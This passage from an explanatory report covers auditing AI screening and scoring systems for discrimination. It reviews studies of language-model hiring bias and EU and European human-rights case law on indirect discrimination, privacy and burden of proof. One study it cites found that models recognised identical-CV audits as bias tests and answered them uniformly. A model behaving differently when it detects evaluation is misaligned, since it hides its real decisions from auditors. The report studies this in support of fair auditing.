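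The researchers applied this to four models whose weights are public. Gaps that had reached 11 points fell to under 1 point in most settings, and always to under 2.5, even though the directions came from invented scenarios and the tests used real CVs. The method also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings without bias, the overall acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points.

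If bias drops after this edit, that is causal evidence that the model was using information about race. Finding a direction for race only shows that the model contains this information, much as a proxy test shows that an input does. If the model contained the information but didn't use it, neutralising the direction would leave the gap unchanged. The edit is like deleting the lender's district deduction and running the formula again.

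The method can also reveal how a model infers a characteristic. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the CVs and added membership of a college alumni network. Models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory, which are predominantly white. Neutralising the directions for race and gender, which came from texts unrelated to colleges, removed most of the gap. The models were probably inferring race from the college, not just responding to its prestige or the subjects it is known for, so deleting names from CVs would not have prevented the bias.

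The direction may capture more than race, because subtracting averages picks up anything that differs between the two sets of texts. If the names in one set also suggest a different social class, the direction will partly reflect class. The test shows that something along this direction causes the gap, but the auditor still has to argue that it is race.

### Tracing a preference back to training

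Removing a direction shows that a model uses a characteristic, but not where the preference came from. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, looked for the origin in the models' training. They tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, a model made 400 choices between two candidates with different qualifications. Each CV stated the candidate's gender, race and whether they had a disability. A regression then separated the effects of these facts from those of the qualifications:

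log odds of choosing the first candidate = sum of (weight × difference between the two candidates), over all qualifications and characteristics

Twenty of the models had been through alignment, a later stage of training that teaches models to follow instructions and human norms. These models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. These percentages are relative, so they look larger than the percentage-point gaps that other studies report. In 100 choices between two otherwise identical candidates, the models would pick a woman over a man about 53 times, a Black candidate over a white one about 52 times, and a disabled candidate over a non-disabled one about 48 times.

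All 20 models favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates, while the results for disability varied more between models. In past experiments with fictitious applications, human employers, by contrast, gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants, and disabled applicants 41% fewer than non-disabled ones.

To isolate the effect of alignment, Wang and colleagues compared ten models with their versions from before alignment. Alignment increased the advantages for women and Black candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the penalty for disability. This comparison is the study's best evidence because it holds each model's design constant.

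Alignment also amplified the effect of qualifications, making their weights three to five times as large. Before alignment, the models hardly responded to anything in a CV. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew only somewhat faster than the weights on qualifications, and the disability penalty grew more slowly. Part of the change may be that the models stopped choosing almost at random, which makes any consistent preference easier to see. This matters for deciding how to retrain a model, but a disabled candidate faces the same penalty whatever the explanation.

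Wang and colleagues then asked why disability fared differently. Olmo-3 was the only model family in the study with fully public training data, so they examined the 110,295 examples in its safety alignment data. Of these, 4.6% mentioned disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The difference was larger for examples that argued for a group's equal standing, which were 34% less common for disability than for gender and 40% less common than for race.

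They also gave the larger Olmo-3 model the same pair of CVs twice, changing one fact about a candidate the second time, and measured how far the change moved the model's internal activations towards choosing that candidate. In the deeper layers, alignment had made the effect of being a woman or Black more favourable to the candidate and the effect of being disabled less favourable. In two other models, alignment was again least favourable to disabled candidates.

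Both findings fit the idea that limited training data led to worse treatment, but neither proves it. Gender, race and disability are only three points of comparison, and disability differs from the other two in more than its share of the data. The layer analysis measured how the information contributes to the decision but, unlike Karvonen and Marks's edit, did not remove it. A better test would be to add material on disability to the training data, retrain the model and see whether the penalty shrinks.

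### Turning internal activity into text

An auditor can only look for a direction if they know which characteristic to look for. Newer tools describe an activation in ordinary language without being told what to find. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's version, which uses two copies of the audited model. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, so a useful description has to contain much of the information in the activation.

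These descriptions can include a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer them from context. An auditor could use them to spot when a model has inferred a characteristic not given in a CV. However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they used independent methods to support the tool's findings in their audits.

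Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, whereas translating a model's activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now uses such tools as the basis for monitors on its deployed models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This admission is more credible than praise would be, because Anthropic is assessing its own tools.

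For a rights audit, even an accurate description is only evidence to follow up. "The candidate is probably a woman" shows that the model inferred her sex, but the auditor must still show that this affected the decision, by neutralising the direction or changing the CV. The tools also offer the candidate little help. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to interact with models' internal workings, found that most existing interfaces serve expert auditors and few serve lay users.

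### Testing with paired applications

Behavioural tests need only query access. In a paired-application test, which is a controlled change test for text, the auditor submits applications that are identical except for a detail such as the name, and compares the answers. Researchers have long used the method on human employers. Results for language models conflict, even among studies that asked about one candidate at a time. Some found that models favoured women and minorities, and others found that they penalised minorities.

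An earlier study of charitable aid suggested that the direction of a model's bias can depend on the format of the question. The models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking several side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the same reversal occurred in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In each field, they combined 12 profiles with 40 names suggesting a man or woman who was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four candidates.

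Three fields, three formats and four groups gave 36 planned comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about two would look significant by chance, so Vohra and Ravikiran corrected for the number of tests. None of the 36 was significant after the correction, and the reversal did not appear. The nearest thing to an effect was that Black job applicants got ratings 0.047 points higher than white ones on the five-point scale.

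A finding of no effect means little if the test could not have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked their test's sensitivity by planting artificial disparities in their ranking data. The test estimated a planted gap of 0.5 standard deviations at 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish gaps of 0.1 or less from zero. For hiring rankings, they added enough data to rule out a penalty as large as the one in the aid study, but they could not rule it out for lending or triage rankings.

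Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The margin of error on the difference is wide enough that the two effects could be equal, or the demographic effect could be larger. Either way, an auditor who always listed the white candidate first could mistake an effect of position for one of race.

The study also undermines a common way of testing for bias. When the researchers showed models the same profile under four names suggesting different races, the models ranked all four equally every time. They also did so when the four candidates were of the same race and differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked what such requests were for, the models described 89% of both kinds as tests of fairness or bias. A tie between identical CVs therefore shows little about how a model would choose between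 real candidates, whose CVs are never identical.

To disguise the test, the researchers mixed profiles of different quality and rotated the names among them. The models then described only 2% of requests as bias tests when answering in their own words. When given a list of possible purposes, they chose "fairness test" for 70% of the disguised requests, but also for 74% of requests in which race did not vary. Listing that option had evidently prompted the models to choose it.

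Vohra and Ravikiran also report a mistake in their check on the wording of the instructions. The schedule had put Black names on weaker applications, which made Black applicants' ratings seem 0.32 points lower under one version. When the researchers compared similar applications, the effect of the wording fell to 0.01 points.

### Why the results conflict

The four studies' hiring tests differ in almost everything that could affect the result:

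| Study | How the model learned the group | What the model had to do | Prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Names, or a college | Answer yes or no on one real CV | Employer details or a top-10% limit | Gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Names, pronouns or other details | Give reasons, then answer yes or no on one real CV | A job description | Gaps of about 3 to 5 points in the same direction |
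| Wang and colleagues | A direct statement | Choose between two differently qualified candidates | The requirements of the role | Women and Black candidates chosen more often, disabled candidates less often |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Names | Rate, answer yes or no, or rank four | Brief instructions only | No gap that survived correction |

On yes-or-no hiring decisions, Vohra and Ravikiran estimated the gap between Black and white names at −0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error from −0.5 to +0.2. That estimate is precise enough to rule out a gap of 3 points for their models, profiles and prompts taken together, so a lack of data does not explain the last row.

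The brief prompts are a more likely reason. Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with a simple prompt, and the gaps emerged only when they added realistic details, so their results are compatible with Vohra and Ravikiran's. The newer models may also be less biased. Testing them on the more realistic prompts would distinguish between the two explanations.

The choice of applications could also matter, because a name can change a yes-or-no answer only in a borderline case, and the 12 profiles may have included few of these. Wang and colleagues instead forced a choice between the candidates in each pair, so even a slight preference could affect the result. They also stated each candidate's characteristics outright, and a model is less likely to overlook these than a name.

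Vohra and Ravikiran did not test disability, so the two studies do not conflict on it. A company that cited Vohra and Ravikiran's study as proof that language models screen fairly would be leaving out disabled people, the only one of the three groups that Wang and colleagues found at a disadvantage.

I give the most weight to the realistic tests on whether bias can occur, but I wouldn't use any of these studies to judge whether a particular employer's system is biased. The gaps appeared and disappeared with changes as small as a paragraph about the company, so results from one prompt don't carry over to another.

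### What an auditor should require

A test of the underlying model, such as a developer might publish, is not enough. An auditor should ask for query access to the system as the employer or lender uses it, with the same model version, instructions, company text, answer format and reasoning settings. A change to any of these calls for a new test. Beyond that, a sound test should:

- use real applications, or close imitations, with plenty of borderline cases
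- vary the wording of the instructions and the order of candidates
- give each group equally strong applications, and check this again in every subsample
- plant a disparity of known size to confirm that the test can detect it
- cover disability, age and other protected characteristics, as well as race and sex
- report the smallest gap that it could have found.

 

The last item often depends on sample size. If changing a white name to a Black one gets 8% of applications accepted that would otherwise be rejected, and 5% rejected that would otherwise be accepted, the gap is 3 percentage points. An auditor making only that comparison would need about 1,100 pairs of applications for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Finding no gap in a test of 100 pairs would be very weak evidence that none exists.

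The organisation should keep the model's written reasons, because they sometimes reveal an improper factor, but the auditor should not accept them as proof that a factor played no part. If paired tests find a gap and the auditor can get access to the model's internals, neutralising the relevant direction in its activations can help show what the model is responding to. Access is easiest when the organisation runs a model with public weights. With a commercial model, the auditor usually depends on the developer's cooperation.

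Even a perfect paired test can miss gaps in outcomes between groups, because it changes only the chosen detail. If an auditor changed only the names on applications to the invented lender, the results would stay the same because its formula doesn't use names. The lender would still approve 72.5% of group A and 50% of group B. A language model that marks people down for career breaks or informal English could produce the same kind of gap while passing every test based on names. The auditor therefore also needs the system's real decisions, broken down by group.

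## From an explanation to a finding about rights

The auditor of the invented lender has measured a disparity, divided it among the inputs and checked the explanations against the formula, but this does not establish that the lender broke the law. European courts decide whether it did by asking a fixed series of questions, and a description of the model is much more useful for answering some of them than others.

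### The test for indirect discrimination

Under EU law, a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if the organisation using it can show that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is suitable and necessary for achieving that aim. The European Court of Human Rights applies a similar test.

The court first identifies the rule and asks whether it is neutral. An explanation helps most at this point, because nobody can challenge a rule they don't know about. The lender's district rule is neutral on its face, but the reasons for listing those districts could mean it is not neutral.

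The Court of Justice considered a similar proxy in *CHEZ* (2015). An electricity company had mounted its meters six to seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, and at 1.7 metres elsewhere. The Court held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons connected with the ethnic origin of most residents. Otherwise, it could still be indirect discrimination.

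The distinction matters because EU legislation allows only a few listed exceptions for direct discrimination. The Council of Europe's *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination* (2025) expects judges to treat most proxies as indirect discrimination, unless a proxy is "inextricably" linked to the protected characteristic. To find out why the lender chose its districts, an auditor would need emails, meeting minutes and earlier versions of the list.

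An auditor can establish disadvantage mostly from approval rates, and could find the lender's 22.5-point gap without knowing anything about the model. The explanation links that gap to the district rule. EU law has no fixed ratio like four-fifths, so the court decides whether the difference is large enough and whether it could be due to chance. With 20 applicants in each group, 14 approvals against 10 would be very weak evidence of a real difference.

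The lender would probably say that it aims to avoid bad loans. Courts readily accept aims like this, and the evidence for them is in the lender's policies and records, not in its model.

Suitability is harder to prove. The lender has to show that people in listed districts default more often than people elsewhere with the same income and time in the job. An explanation shows that the model uses the district, but only repayment records can show whether the district predicts default. Out of 1,000 applicants from each group, the lender refuses 275 purely because of their address, so it has no repayment records for them. It approves 175 people in the listed districts, but all of them have seven years in the job, while 150 of the 275 refused have only one. The lender might have records from before it introduced the rule, or it could lend to a random sample of the people it now refuses.

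A rule is necessary only if no less harmful rule would achieve its aim. Searching for fairer models produces alternatives, such as cutting the lender's deduction to 2 points, but comparing them with the current rule again requires repayment records. Evidence that a less harmful rule would work can also come from other companies. In *CHEZ*, the Bulgarian equality body argued that other electricity distributors had gone back to placing meters at a normal height and used different methods to prevent theft.

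Even if no alternative works as well, the court can still find the harm to group B out of proportion to the losses avoided. That is a value judgment, and an auditor can only state both sides accurately, which here are 250 refusals in group B for every 1,000 applicants and the cost of the extra defaults.

Reasons invented after a decision may not justify it. Thompsons' *Brunnhofer v Bank der Osterreichischen Postparkasse AG* describes an Austrian bank that paid a woman a smaller monthly supplement than a male colleague and blamed her performance. The Court of Justice held in 2001 that the two employees' performance after they were hired could not justify a pay difference set when they were hired. An auditor should therefore ask for the reasons the lender recorded when it adopted the district rule. A consultant's later analysis might show that the rule works, but not that the lender introduced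 it for that reason.

### Who has to prove what

Few claimants could prove every step, so EU law divides the burden of proof. The claimant has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The organisation must then prove that there was none, by showing that the rule either causes no disadvantage or is justified.

Statistics can be enough to raise the presumption. According to the case summary *Specialarbejderforbundet i Danmark v Dansk Industri*, a 1995 judgment holds that if significant statistics show an appreciable pay difference between a mainly female job and a mainly male job of equal value, the employer must justify it. The applicant refused by the lender could not raise the presumption with her own notice alone, but she probably could with the approval rates of both groups.

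Secrecy can make the claimant's task easier. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer paid supplements on top of basic wages, using criteria that ICLR's *Handels-og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening* (1991) describes as "known only to employer". A union compared the pay of 157 workers and found that men earned 6.85% more on average. The women could not show which criterion had caused the difference. The Court of Justice held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency and women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate.

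A scoring model that nobody outside the company can examine closely resembles that pay system. But the women in *Danfoss* had the average pay figures, and people who suspect a model often have nothing comparable.

In *Meister* (2012), the claimant had no such figures. Galina Meister, a software developer born in Russia, applied twice for a job at a German company. The company rejected her both times without interviewing her or giving reasons, and would not tell her whether it had hired somebody else. The Court of Justice held that she had no right to that information, but that a court deciding whether to presume discrimination may consider a refusal to disclose any information, along with other facts, such as whether she was clearly qualified.

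Opacity alone therefore does not prove discrimination and is only a factor to consider, but together with a measured gap between groups it can shift the burden of proof. Outside auditors should keep a record of every request the company refused, because a claimant may later be able to use it.

The rules on proof help less than they appear to. The Council of Europe reports that national courts sometimes demand a lot of evidence before they shift the burden. Automated decisions also isolate people, so applicants rarely discover that the system treated a similar person better. The explanation that the Court of Justice required in the Dun & Bradstreet case could help by letting people compare themselves with others, real or hypothetical.

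Once the burden has shifted, an accurate explanation of the gap may still fail to justify it. The British case *Enderby* (1993) concerned speech therapists, nearly all women, who earned less than pharmacists and clinical psychologists. The case summary *Discrimination – Shifting Burden of Proof* records the employer's defence that separate negotiations had set each profession's pay and that none was biased. The headnotes published by Lexploria show that the Court of Justice did not accept this as a justification. A lender that said "our model simply learned this from past repayments" would be offering the same kind of defence, because it would be explaining where the rule came from without showing the court why the lender needs it.

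### The decisions on Facebook's job adverts

Two decisions about Facebook show how much outsiders can find out without seeing a model. In 2022 and 2023 the campaign group Global Witness placed adverts for real vacancies in several countries, including France and the Netherlands. It did not ask Facebook to target either sex, and let Facebook's algorithm choose the audience.

The results followed gender stereotypes. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs such as mechanic, and women 78.6% of the audience for jobs such as preschool teacher. The figures were difficult for Meta to dispute because, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*, the data came from Ad Manager, Facebook's own tool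 for advertisers.

On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, found that Meta, Facebook's owner, had indirectly discriminated by gender. The complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, summarise its reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. Global Witness's research established a presumption of discrimination, which Meta's Irish subsidiary failed to rebut. The Institute also held that the company had to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and neutralise any it found, and had not shown that it did so. According to MediaLaws, Meta acknowledged that the algorithm could use data on gender.

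France's Défenseur des droits, which has a similar role, ruled on a complaint based on the same research on 10 October 2025. HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* quotes its conclusion that the system treats users "differently because of their gender". The Défenseur recommended that Meta deliver job adverts without discriminating and report back within three months. Meta told Reuters, in a story carried by LexisNexis, that it disagreed and was considering its options.

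Test adverts and the company's own audience figures were enough to establish the presumption without inspecting the model, and Meta then had to explain what its algorithm did. But neither body can force Meta to comply, and a court might have examined a justification more closely. According to Global Witness, when it complained in the UK, Facebook said that its system tries to show people the adverts they will be "most interested in". A court would have to decide whether this aim is legitimate for job adverts, and whether pursuing it requires such lopsided audiences.

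### Is evidence of outcomes enough?

These decisions support a wider argument that auditors should measure outcomes and leave the workings of the model to the company. The law defines indirect discrimination by its effects. Explanations take time, require access and may misrepresent how the model works. If claimants had to explain the model before they could win, companies would have a reason to keep it secret.

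The UK Supreme Court largely took this view in *Essop v Home Office* (2017). Civil servants had to pass a test to be eligible for promotion. The pass rate for ethnic minority candidates was 40.3% of the rate for white candidates, and nobody knew why. The Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the difference, but did have to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered it themselves by failing. An employer could still try to show that a particular person had failed for an unrelated reason, such as not turning up on time.

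Causes matter as soon as someone has to justify the disparity or end it. In *Danfoss*, the Court of Justice shifted the burden of proof to the employer, then considered whether each of its pay criteria could justify the disparity. The Court held that if rewards for the quality of work consistently favoured men, the employer must have misapplied the criterion, since it was inconceivable that women's work was generally worse. Rewards for training were acceptable if the training mattered for the workers' specific tasks. Length of service needed no special justification, a view that the Court later qualified. The Court could not have told these criteria apart by looking only at the average pay gap.

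If the cause is unknown, it may also be unclear who is responsible. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes an experiment in which researchers simulated Google users who declared themselves male or female. Google showed the simulated men more adverts from a career coaching agency that promised large salaries. The researchers could not tell why. The cause could have been the agency's choices, other advertisers' bids or Google's own system, and each would call for a different respondent and remedy.

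Under Title VII, as amended in 1991, US workers who claim disparate impact must identify from the beginning the particular employment practice that causes it. They may challenge the whole process as one practice only if they can show that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. An auditor working for claimants in the United States will therefore need disparity attribution earlier than one in Europe.

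On balance, evidence of an AI system's outcomes is enough to start a European case, and to win it if the organisation has no good answer. If the organisation gives a serious answer, the case also needs an explanation of how the system produced those outcomes. By then the organisation carries the burden of proof, so it should have to supply the explanation, and the auditor's main job is to check it.

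An equality body can also order an organisation to find the cause. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights did something like this in 2023 with Breeze, a dating app company that suspected its matching algorithm of disadvantaging dark-skinned users. The Institute considered the suspicion justified and decided that Breeze had to prevent the discrimination (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*).

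### Privacy and the need to verify

A system may violate the right to private life because nobody can check it. The leading example is SyRI (System Risk Indication), which Dutch authorities used to look for fraud involving benefits, taxes and labour rules. The legislation let them link 17 categories of personal data, including employment, housing, debts and education. A risk model then flagged people for possible investigation.

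Civil society organisations sued the state, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the legislation too opaque and too hard to verify to strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy.

The state had refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that disclosure would let people adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. It told the court that the system did not use self-learning algorithms, but the court could not check this. People were not automatically told that SyRI had processed their data, even if it had flagged them.

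The court did not find that SyRI discriminated, but it noted that the authorities had used the system only in "problem districts", which created a risk of bias against poorer people and people with a migration background. Because no outsider could examine the model, the court could not tell whether the safeguards dealt with that risk.

Opacity helped the claimants in the SyRI case more than it would have in a discrimination case. In *Danfoss*, the claimants needed evidence of a pay gap before secrecy counted against the employer. In the SyRI case, the court struck down the legislation without evidence that the model had treated any particular person wrongly. The Council of Europe reports that in *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), a case about facial recognition, the European Court of Human Rights also took into account that Russian law required no record of the technology's use, which made that use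 harder to prove.

A faithful explanation would have addressed only part of the Hague court's criticism. It could have shown which data the model used and whether the model needed all 17 categories. But the court was also concerned about the amount of data and the lack of an independent review before each project. An auditor assessing privacy needs to know where the data come from, who sees them and how long they are kept, and most of that information lies outside the model.

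### Fair procedure and access to benefits

Explanations are useful evidence of whether a procedure is fair, because they are part of the procedure. An auditor can rerun the cases behind a sample of decision letters and check whether the stated reasons match what the system did. The auditor can also check whether the letters contain enough detail for someone to spot a mistake. The lender's notices would contain too little if they mentioned only years in the job.

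Explanations cannot show whether other parts of a procedure were fair, such as whether the official who signed a decision had the time and authority to overrule the score, or whether appeals succeed. The auditor needs case files, interviews and the rate at which staff overrule the system to assess these. If staff have confirmed the system's recommendation in 499 of 500 cases, the human review may be a formality, but the recommendations could also be very good. Giving staff some cases in which the auditor knows the recommendation is wrong would help to distinguish the two.

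In benefits cases, most of the harm happens after the system scores a claimant. The Council of Europe describes fraud detection systems that create a class of "suspicious individuals" who find it hard to challenge their status. An explanation can show which inputs make a claimant look suspicious, but not how many eligible people lost money, how long they waited to get it back, or who gave up claiming. An auditor can find that out only by following up the people the system flagged, along with a random sample of others.

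Fifteen organisations have taken France's family benefits agency, CNAF, to the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court. They are challenging a model that CNAF uses to choose whom to investigate. The model disadvantages women and people in poverty, among others. Poverty is not one of the six grounds in the EU's discrimination directives. The EU Charter and the European Convention on Human Rights have open lists of grounds, which include property and social origin. An auditor who compares results only for the characteristics in the directives could miss the group that the system affects most.

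### A faithful explanation of the wrong objective

A model can do exactly what its designers asked and still harm people's rights because the designers chose the wrong goal. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) gives the example of an employer that trains a model to find good employees and defines "good" as rarely late. If people from immigrant backgrounds are poorer on average and live further from work, the model will put them at a disadvantage even if they do the job better. A faithful explanation would show that the model predicts punctuality, which sounds reasonable.

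The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from US health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial model that did not use race as an input. Hospitals used the model to choose patients for extra help, such as more attention from nurses and more appointments. At the hospital they examined, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically.

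The model predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Its predictions of cost were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The model therefore gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score.

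SHAP values or a surrogate model would probably not have exposed this bias. They would have shown that the model relied on past costs, diagnoses and medication, all plausible signs of medical need. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found no bias either. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they had the patients' medical records and compared the scores with health as well as cost.

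To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure measures the gap between the selection and actual need, and a better model might not close all of it. The researchers also trained their own models on different objectives. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers changed only the objective, which confirms that it was a large part of the problem.

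In the legal test, the choice of objective belongs under suitability. The hospital aimed to help the patients with the greatest need, but predicted cost was a poor way to find them. An auditor should therefore ask early what the model predicts and how that differs from what the organisation says it wants. The auditor can often find the answer in the documentation, without access to the model. To measure the consequences, though, the auditor needs data on the real goal, and organisations that chose a substitute often did so because they lacked that data.

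### Combining findings on several rights

An audit that covers several rights produces different kinds of findings, and somebody has to combine them into an overall judgment. In *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, Mantelero (2026) proposes a method for researchers applying for EU funding and describes it as aligned with the AI Act's duty to assess effects on rights. The European Commission's research department published the note in May 2026, with a warning that it is not official EU guidance.

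The method rates each right separately, according to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. For every right that a system might affect, the assessor considers four things:

- how probable the harm is
- how many people it could reach
- how serious it would be
- how hard it would be to put right

Probability and reach determine the likelihood rating, while seriousness and difficulty of repair determine the severity rating. Likelihood and severity together give the right a level of low, medium, high or very high. The note does not convert the levels into numbers or average them across rights. Mantelero also led the working group behind an earlier Catalan model with a four-level scale, and told APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, that an even number of levels keeps assessors from placing everything in the middle.

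An assessor might rate the invented lender like this:

| Right | Level | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | Very high | In group B, the lender refuses 250 of every 1,000 applicants purely because of their address |
| Effective remedy | High | Notices mention only years in the job |
| Private life | Low | The model uses three ordinary inputs |
| Freedom of expression | Low | The lender does not look at what applicants say or write |

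If the levels counted as 1 to 4, the average would be 2.25, or roughly medium. Adding rights that the lender barely affects would lower it further. An average can therefore hide the worst finding, and it gives assessors an incentive to pad the list.

Explanations help the assessor rate how probable the harm is and how many people the rule affects. They help less in rating how serious a refusal is and how hard it is to put right. For those ratings, the assessor has to find out whether people can borrow elsewhere and what happens to them if they can't.

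Mantelero (2024) argued against using a single index to measure effects on rights, and criticised Canada's assessment tool for government systems and an early proposal for HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method. The Council of Europe (2026) has since published its own version of HUDERIA, so the criticism of HUDERIA may no longer apply.

In Canada's tool, officials answer a questionnaire and each answer earns points. The total, as a percentage of the maximum, places a system in one of four levels. In the version in use in 2024, a department that scored at least 80% on questions about its safeguards could deduct 15% from its impact score. An impact score of 80% would fall to 68%, which would move the system from the highest level to the one below. Safeguards such as consultation and documentation may well reduce harm, but the deduction is the same whether or not they address the right that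 the system threatens.

Scoring tools always produce the same result from the same answers, outsiders can check the sum, and the scores give a government with hundreds of systems a way to decide which to examine first. Verbal ratings are less consistent, because one assessor's "high" may be another's "medium". A table that combines likelihood and severity into a verbal risk level is also a scoring rule. There is a strong case against adding up different rights, but it is no reason to avoid numbers within each one. The lender's assessment should state the 22.5-point gap in approvals as well as calling the risk very high.

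Software is starting to make the separate ratings easier to produce. In a free program from the Catalan authority, users enter four ratings for each affected right, then the planned safeguards, and the program recalculates the remaining risk (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). The authority warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns that reducing the assessment to a checklist is dangerous and says it must inform the decision to use a system instead of justifying it afterwards.

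A system can be unlawful even if its remaining risk is low. The AI Act requires providers to reduce risks until what remains is "acceptable", while the EU Charter permits a limit on a right only if the limit has a basis in law, respects the essence of the right, and is necessary and proportionate. The Council of Europe sees a tension between the two, and notes that complying with the AI Act is no defence to a discrimination claim. Risk ratings help decide what to investigate and fix first, but each right needs its own legal test. If the lender cannot justify its district rule, it fails the discrimination test even if it protects applicants' privacy well.
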